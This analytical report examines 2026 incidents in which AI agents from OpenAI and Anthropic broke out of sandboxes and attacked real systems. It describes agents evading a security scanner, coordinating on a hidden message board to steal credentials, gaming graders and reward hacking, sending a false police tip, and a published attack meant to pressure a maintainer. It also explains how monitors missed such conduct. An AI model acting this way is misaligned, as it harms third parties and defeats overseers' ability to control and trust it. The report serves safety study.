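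ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a later attempt to ease the bottleneck, a fund of $35 million in usage credits, announced in August, to help open-source developers fix flaws. Johnson reports that by November US policymakers were concerned about outages that widespread patching seemed to have partly caused. Publishing a patch also puts those who do not install it at greater risk, since attackers can sometimes work out the flaw from the patch.

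The attacks the NCSC described used old weaknesses that the victims could have fixed earlier, and NCSC officials thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. The attacks therefore aren't evidence that Glasswing failed to remove new weaknesses. Glasswing's supporters would have hoped to see no novel exploits, but their absence is only weak evidence in Glasswing's favour, because attackers had little need for them while so many familiar weaknesses remained open.

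On 1 December the NCSC issued a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, in which the testers had planted no flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. A few months' warning is very useful to organisations that can do this, but of little use to those still running software with years-old flaws, because attackers can already break into it with the open models they have.

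## AI agents that work around limits to finish a task

The attackers in the National Cyber Security Centre's warning chose to break in and used AI tools to do it. In several incidents in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems although nobody had told them to attack those companies. The agents were trying to finish a task, usually a test of their hacking ability. The people who set the task also wanted the restriction to hold, but the model went around it.

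### A long-running model at OpenAI

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Unlike earlier models, it often kept trying when it met a barrier in its test environment, and it sometimes acted outside that environment.

In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the sandbox blocked outside access. But the test came from a public contest whose instructions tell entrants to submit their results on GitHub. The model took an hour to get past the sandbox and then posted its entry on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on submitting there.

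The harm was slight. OpenAI mainly lost control over what it published and when. It quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model evaded the scanner and openly stated that it was doing so.

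OpenAI paused access to the model. The existing controls had checked each action separately and missed sequences in which every step looked acceptable, so OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. It also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old controls had, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

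That assurance covered only the redeployed model. On the day OpenAI published it, the company's investigators linked the break-in at Hugging Face to other agents, which were running in tests without the company's monitors.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 difficult hacking tasks. They worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses on its customers' models.

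The agents got past both limits. They set up a message board, reached the internet, and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

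According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, because they had read that the test checks how an answer was found as well as whether it is correct. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were found, so the extra work could not have raised their scores.

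OpenAI had already tightened its restrictions once, after agents caused an outage on 4 July. It closed the routes it knew about, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the affected service. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to reach the internet and each other. Criminologists would call this displacement by method. The agents may have been unusually quick because OpenAI had trained their model during the weeks when the earlier message board existed.

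Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

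After the incident, OpenAI isolated the main model's weights, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a very severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the alarm in June shows that staff must also act on an alert for it to help.

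### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

Each test asked Claude to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

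| Model | Runs | Harm | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's live data | Recognised that the company was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's infrastructure | Concluded that it was still in a simulation, and continued |
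| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem, and notified Irregular and the organisations four days later. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

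Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the longer-term response. A classifier now blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to check that a sandbox is sealed before they use it, and to state the limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, even though the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false.

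AISI had a similar problem without any misconfiguration. It deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, but the model was meant to stay within the test's scope. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond that scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

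A hacking test encourages a model to break into things, so these incidents might be weak evidence about ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) is more relevant. It describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

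Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier intrusions. It notified each agency and briefed the White House, which then directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. This protects outside websites but makes the tests less realistic.

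A Korean summary of the October report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says the cases described in detail arose during tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Anthropic classed most of them as persistence, meaning Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but acknowledged that people give AI models ambiguous tasks every day.

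Sometimes the limit is a person's decision. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

### Why agents continue

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a reward. If the grader checks only the result, a model can earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI found an example while training models involved in the Hugging Face incident. An agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the hidden original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Such cheating became more common during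 the training that contributed to the main model.

Impossible tasks made persistence more dangerous. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. These 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(93% / 198) / (7% / 700) ≈ 47

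OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they were allowed to reason for longer. Harder tasks probably take more reasoning, so the effects of task difficulty and longer reasoning are hard to separate. Both suggest that agents turned to forbidden methods after running out of permitted ones.

Agents may also exceed limits because they forget their instructions. OpenAI reported in July that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that a model it trained to remember them stayed within its limits for longer. This supports the explanation, but forgetting doesn't explain cases where an agent mentions a limit in its reasoning and exceeds it anyway.

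Conflicting instructions explain part of the model's behavior in the contest case. It was told to post only to Slack and also told to post to GitHub, so trying GitHub was understandable. But it should have stopped when the sandbox blocked the attempt. The conflict does not explain why the model spent an hour getting past the block instead of asking which instruction to follow.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to its models' wrong beliefs about their setting. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise. On this account, the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims.

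In September Anthropic largely withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the run were much more likely to identify the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that allowed it to continue, and had also been reckless.

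Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had looked the most careful because it stopped on its own, but it continued in most reruns, so it may have stopped only by chance.

These differences affect which restriction would work. Lynch and colleagues point out that a model that overlooks a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and proceeds. Clearer instructions would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but they would have been less reliable with Mythos 5, which needed a barrier that worked regardless of what the model believed.

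### Training a model on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic tested whether rewarding a model for cheating leads it to misbehave more widely. It trained a model about the size of its Opus models on 80 of its own reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with an automatic grader. Models had cheated in some of these environments during real training, and reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the rest.

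The researchers then put the model into simulated situations, some of which drew on the Hugging Face and AISI incidents. Another AI model generated the result of every action, so nothing the model did reached a real system. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. It also tampered with its own reward, repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons.

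Anthropic ran the same hacking simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its publicly available models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is more informative because the two versions differ only in the added training. It is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model willing to take long series of harmful actions.

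The experiment is weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents. Its 80 environments were a concentrated set of flawed ones, whereas Anthropic removes or repairs many flawed environments before training its production models. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The experiment does not show how many flawed environments it takes to produce dangerous behaviour.

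Rewarded cheating also seems to explain the recklessness better than it explains the biased reasoning. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Anthropic could not identify a single cause, but more training aimed at good behaviour did reduce biased reasoning in a separate test.

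### Agents and staff who bypass rules

Office workers who bypass security rules usually do so to get their work done, and the agents' behaviour looks similar. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the break-in, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Employers judge staff mainly on their work, and graders judge agents mainly on whether they finish the task, so a rule that makes the task impossible puts both under pressure to work around it.

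Workarounds also spread among agents much as they do among colleagues. One agent wrote in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted permission to proceed, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. But some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. These agents resembled the employees who practise shadow security, protecting their employer's information in their own way.

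Developers can reduce workarounds by giving agents an approved way to stop, just as employers can by giving staff an approved way to do the job. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic asks its outside testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution before a model attempts it.

The comparison breaks down over effort. A member of staff who cannot open a locked file may try a few times and then go to lunch. An agent does not get tired or bored, and the developer pays for its computing time. If each attempt to pass a barrier has an independent chance q of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

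chance of getting through = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt to get around a limit has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who gives up after 10 attempts has about a 1% chance of getting through, while an agent that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance. If agents share what they learn, one success is enough for all of them. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which they are not in practice, and persistence doesn't help against a barrier that has no weakness. A developer can also limit the number of attempts by capping how long an agent may work, though it would then lose some of the difficult work that long-running agents are meant to do.

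Deterrence also breaks down with AI agents. In Dey and colleagues' model of circumvention, effort, punishment and guilt hold people back. An agent has no salary or career to lose, and its run may be over before anyone discovers what it did. Only something like guilt remains, namely whatever reluctance its training has produced.

The same model also suggests that AI agents could respond more sharply than staff to a small change in incentives. If staff differ widely in what they gain from a workaround (α = 2, as in the earlier example), a rise of 0.2 in the average net benefit increases the share who circumvent a control by five percentage points. Copies of one AI model should be much more alike. If α were only 0.1, the same rise could take the share from 0% to 100%. This extrapolates from a model of human behaviour, and the agents that refused to join the break-in show that copies do vary.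 Still, a small change in training or instructions could affect thousands of agents at once.

That uniformity can also help the developer. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. An employer's memo to staff is unlikely to have such an effect. A developer can also retrain the model and read its written reasoning, whereas an employer has to guess what staff are thinking.

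Monitors that read a model's reasoning can still miss misbehaviour. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its July incidents, those that reviewed reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted that reasoning. Anthropic's separate live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behaviour reliably. Training against a monitor may teach a model to evade it. To reduce that risk, Anthropic changed the version of its classifier that it uses in training.

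### Reasons for caution

In Anthropic's July cases, the agents did not have to defeat a restriction to reach the internet, because the connection was already open. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. Poor isolation is a harder explanation to apply to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents still got out. Axios reports that the researchers who investigated that incident expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar ones as agents improve.

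The companies had also switched off safeguards for most of the serious cases. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. The classifiers that check risky actions in its coding tool would have blocked two of them. These results come from retesting known incidents, so they may overstate how well the safeguards would handle a new one. They still suggest that customers face less risk than the incidents alone would imply. The October cases are less reassuring because some came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude, outside any test.

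Serious cases were rare in the records the companies searched. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. In a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, Anthropic found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it had already identified. Mythos Preview tried to circumvent a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for the model.

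Even at a rate of 0.01%, 10 million responses would include 1,000 attempts. The rate also depends on how often a model has both the opportunity and a reason to overstep. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had neither. Mythos 5 had both in AISI's test, and it went out of bounds in 21% of its runs. Neither figure is a good estimate for an agent doing ordinary work with internet access.

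One of the October cases involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model far less capable than Mythos 5. IANS reports that the model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". It left the name and contact fields blank.

Haiku could send a false tip without getting past any barrier, so the incident shows poor judgment more than skill. A less capable model can still overstep, so greater capability cannot be the only cause. But the agents that reached Hugging Face first had to get out of a tested sandbox, which a model like Haiku probably could not have done. A sandbox that contains a weak model's mistakes may therefore fail to contain the same mistakes by a stronger one.

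## Measurements that would show capability growing faster than control

In August 2026, Stokel-Walker wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents' ability to pursue goals was outpacing the systems meant to supervise them. Incidents alone cannot establish this, because an agent's escape from a sandbox shows only that control was too weak that day. The gap between capability and control may have been wider a year earlier.

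Divergence here means that capability grows faster than controllability over several generations of models. It depends on whether the gap between them keeps widening, regardless of the gap's size.

The two trends need a common scale. For agents, one candidate is the number of violations per task that nobody stops in time:

unstopped violations per task = T × r × (1 − d)

The average number of violations per task that go unstopped is T × r × (1 − d), where T is the length of the task in hours of skilled human work, r is the average number of violations per hour of task, and d is the share of violations that a monitor or a person stops. More capable models take on longer tasks, which raises T. Better training lowers r, and better monitoring raises d. If the product keeps rising, capability is growing faster than control. If tasks become ten times as long, developers can keep the product level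 by cutting r to a tenth, or by stopping 95% of violations where they used to stop 50%.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how T is growing is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. In a simple form, the curve is:

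chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of 27 hours and an illustrative β of 1, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours and about 21% of the time on tasks of 100 hours.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours in November, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold in a year.

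The growth rate seems more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour estimate might really be 12 or 62 hours. The doubling time could also change if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, but this possible bias remains untested.

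Each doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, the usual assumption that doublings are equally difficult held fairly well, so recent doublings should be easier to compare with one another than the early ones.

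A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from a general capability index with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. If these findings are right, control in ordinary work doesn't have to improve as quickly as METR's trend implies. But because the comparison uses extrapolated horizons, it is weaker evidence against the horizons METR measured.

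### Control per hour and control per task

Suppose an agent has a constant 0.1% chance of violating a limit in each human-hour of task length. The chance of at least one violation in a task of T hours is:

chance per task = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^T

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a violation in each hour of work, it has a 2.7% chance of at least one violation in a 27-hour task and about a 24% chance in a 270-hour task. At METR's doubling time, horizons would grow from 27 to 270 hours in about a year. Almost a quarter of the agent's longest tasks would then include a violation, even if its hourly rate had not changed.

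| Chance of violation per hour | 1-hour task | 27-hour task | 270-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 24% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

To keep the risk per task at 2.7%, the developer would have to cut the hourly rate to 0.01% within the year. The hourly rate would have to halve about as often as the time horizon doubles.

A longer task does not add risk if it only replaces shorter ones, because twenty-seven separate one-hour tasks carry the same 2.7% chance of at least one violation. But a person can check the result after each short task, and may have no natural point to intervene in a long one. Developers may also hand over more work in total once agents can manage it, which would raise total violations even if the hourly rate did not rise.

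A constant hourly rate is a simplification. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that agents overstep mostly when they get stuck, so a long task with no obstacles may be safer than a short impossible one. Researchers could check this by giving successive models tasks of different lengths and recording when each violation occurs.

### Hours needed to defeat safeguards

Control over users needs a different measure, such as the time AISI's experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, although every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

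This evidence suggests that control was improving quickly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which contains the result, also found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. If the two generations were a year apart, capability in those areas would have grown about 2.8-fold while the time needed to defeat the safeguards grew 40-fold. But the 40-fold figure measures how much longer an attacker needs to get in, not how much more the attacker gains, which is affected by capability.

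The report dates from December 2025, and later results are harder to compare with it. Outside testers spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find these jailbreaks at a constant rate, that result suggests an average search time of at least about 330 hours (95% confidence). But AISI made progress towards one in a short test, so testers' skill may matter more than the number of hours they spend.

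An average across companies would also be misleading. The trade association techUK notes that the level of protection in AISI's tests varies substantially between developers and between types of misuse. An attacker can choose the capable model with the weakest safeguards, so the figure to track is the time needed to defeat those safeguards. If five developers' safeguards withstand 40 hours of expert work and a sixth developer's withstand one hour, the average is 33.5 hours, but an attacker who knows which developer's are weakest needs only one hour.

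AI can also do some of the attacker's work. If it does nine-tenths of the search for a way past a safeguard, an expert who used to need 10 hours now needs one, even though the safeguard has not changed. AISI could allow for this by giving its experts the best AI tools available at each test. If the hours needed still rose, that would be strong evidence against capability growing faster than control.

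### Violation rates across generations of Claude

Anthropic published the most detailed comparison of agents in September, after testing eight of its models. One scenario used a simulated internet to recreate the kind of hacking exercise in which Claude had broken into real systems. A model could solve the exercise only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. A separate scenario used ordinary coding and data tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

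| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

If capability were steadily outgrowing control, violations would rise, or at least not fall, as models became more capable. Mythos 5.1 is the most capable model in the table, but it did severe harm in 33% of runs, against 82% for Mythos 5. With 150 runs per model, the margin of error is six to eight points, so chance cannot explain the drop. Opus 5 is less useful for this comparison because Anthropic found it substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws.

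The apparent trend depends heavily on which models are compared. The rate of severe harm rose from 22% for Opus 4.7 to 39% for Opus 4.8 and 82% for Mythos 5, which taken alone might suggest that control was collapsing. A comparison starting at Mythos 5 would show a rapid recovery. From Opus 4.7 to Mythos 5.1, the rate rose by half in the hacking exercise and fell from 48% to zero in the sandbox test. These results count against a steady trend in either direction.

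The improvement since Mythos 5 may also be smaller than it looks. Anthropic built the hacking scenario to reproduce behaviour that had already appeared, mostly in Mythos 5. A test based on one model's worst failure will tend to make that model look unusually bad, and later models may have weaknesses the test doesn't cover. An automated auditor also adapted each run to draw out bad behaviour, so Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates or order of the models.

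In other Anthropic experiments, the models' behavior depended heavily on their instructions and context. When researchers restarted one of the real incidents just before Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website, the model acted against the site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and a clear prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. Opus 5 always held back on its next step when it took over a transcript from Mythos 5, but almost never did when it took over one from the internal research model.

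AISI's results suggest that Mythos 5 was an exception. Stokel-Walker reports that AISI ran 122 tests on seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions across ten tests. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 tests (21%). The other six models did so in one of their 79 tests (about 1.3%), a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside Anthropic, opinions differ on what such behaviour means. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that AI companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it and still cannot, which suggests that it is hard to fix. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said that these agents were built to find exploits and did what people asked. If she is right, we can learn little about ordinary work from violation rates in hacking tests, and the sandbox column, where the downward trend is also clearer,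 is the better guide.

### Delay before detection

A violation does less damage if someone notices it while it is happening. AISI's agents were active from 25 to 28 July, according to the institute's paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. General monitoring eventually detected unusual network traffic, but AISI had no dedicated live monitoring of the tests. Anthropic discovered its own incidents only by searching old records, in one case about seven months later.

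Each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. A check days later can help repair the damage, but it cannot stop the run. The useful figure for judging whether capability is growing faster than control is therefore the share of violations that someone stops in time (d in the formula above).

The average delay in detecting violations is a poor measure because it can rise when detection improves. Suppose a company detects ten violations after one day each, then searches its old records and finds two more from 200 days earlier. The average jumps from one day to 34, although the company now misses fewer violations. Companies can avoid this problem by planting test violations, because they know how many they planted and when each one began.

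Anthropic's retesting of its incidents came close to such a measurement. A monitor that reviews completed runs flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. With the internal research model, however, the monitor noticed the harm only because the model had described it in its reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore help or mislead a monitor, depending on the model.

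The newest evidence on this measure suggests that capability is growing faster than control. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. If monitors catch a smaller share of violations (lower d) while tasks grow longer (higher T), both changes increase the number of unstopped violations. The findings are still only a warning, because developers may find other ways to detect the same behaviour.

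### Misuse on unrestricted substitutes

Even perfect control over one company's model would not show that misuse was under control, because people can switch to altered open-weight models. Investigators could track this switching by recording which model each offender used and calculating the share of known cases that involved an unrestricted one. Today providers count misuse on their own services, but nobody has a full count of misuse on private machines, so nobody can calculate a weighted displacement quotient for AI misuse.

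The share would be easy to misread without the total. Suppose investigators know of 80 attacks a month that used restricted models and 20 that used unrestricted ones. After companies tighten their safeguards, two different outcomes would produce the same share.

| | Restricted models | Unrestricted models | Total | Unrestricted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Safeguards prevent most misuse | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60% |
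| Misuse of unrestricted models surges | 80 | 120 | 200 | 60% |

In the first outcome, some attackers have moved but total attacks have halved. In the second, attacks have doubled and the safeguards have not reduced them. A rising share is a sign that capability is growing faster than control only if total harm is rising too. The count should also allow for severity, since one successful attack on a hospital can do more damage than many failed scams.

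Known cases probably understate the share of attacks that use unrestricted models. Providers can search their logs for an attacker's requests, but an attacker who runs a model on a private machine may leave no record that investigators can reach. Better logging by providers would therefore make the unrestricted share appear to fall even if no attacker had changed tools. Police and incident response firms could reduce this bias by reporting how many cases they could not trace to any model.

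### Misleading signs

Reported incidents are the most visible sign of trouble and one of the least reliable. The number depends on four things:

reported incidents = runs × violations per run × share found × share published

Suppose reports of violations by AI agents rose fivefold over 2025 and 2026. If companies ran twice as many agent tasks, and found and published 2.5 times as large a share of the violations, the rate per task would not have changed. If the tasks also became longer, the rate per hour would have fallen. But if the number of tasks doubled and nothing else changed, the rate per task would be 2.5 times as high.

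Disclosure can make an incident count rise suddenly, as it did with Anthropic's. Three of the company's four known break-ins became public on a single day, and the fourth, from January, became public only after a further search. Anthropic has since promised to publish such findings regularly, so its count may well rise even if Claude's behaviour improves. An incident count is informative only if companies publish how many runs they searched and search them the same way each time.

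Scores for refusing harmful requests can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 reliably gave harmless responses to single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Yet the same model took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs in the hacking exercise. Refusal tests measure what a model does when a user asks for something harmful, but in the exercise the model chose harmful actions as a way to finish the task, without being asked for them. Developers can also train on public benchmarks, so a model whose refusal score rises may not refuse more harmful requests outside the test.

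General safety ratings also gave little warning. In April Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released. In June Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low", and a few weeks later it learned what the model had done in its hacking tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the risk rating to "low", even though the new model did better than Mythos 5 in the scenarios above. The higher rating probably reflects what Anthropic learned over the summer more than any decline in the model.

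A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to correct for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its assessment that this suspicion may be more common than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it expects to be checked may behave worse in real use, so its violation rate in tests would be too low. Mythos 5 gave some sign that an audience matters, because it admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

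A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in real use. In every run of Anthropic's hacking exercise that ended in severe harm, the model reasoned that the situation was fake in some way. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The model was right that it was in a simulation, so it might not have taken some of these actions in a real setting. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 reached that conclusion less often, and were less likely to do severe harm when they did.

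XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. Only better training would be a gain in control, so the disagreement affects how strongly the drop from 82% to 33% suggests that control improved.

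In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sound advice, because the same reasoning accompanied attacks on real systems in the real incidents.

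### Results for and against divergence

Identifying a trend takes about three generations of models at minimum, because Mythos 5 differed so much from the models before and after it. Some of the scenarios should also stay secret. Anthropic sensibly made its new scenarios a standard part of testing before release, but this gives developers a reason to improve their models' results on those scenarios in particular.

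| Measure | Would count for divergence | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours to defeat the weakest leading model, with AI assistance | Flat or falling over three generations | Rising steadily over three generations |
| Violations per human-hour in unchanged, secret scenarios | Falling by less than half each time the time horizon doubles | Falling by half or more each time |
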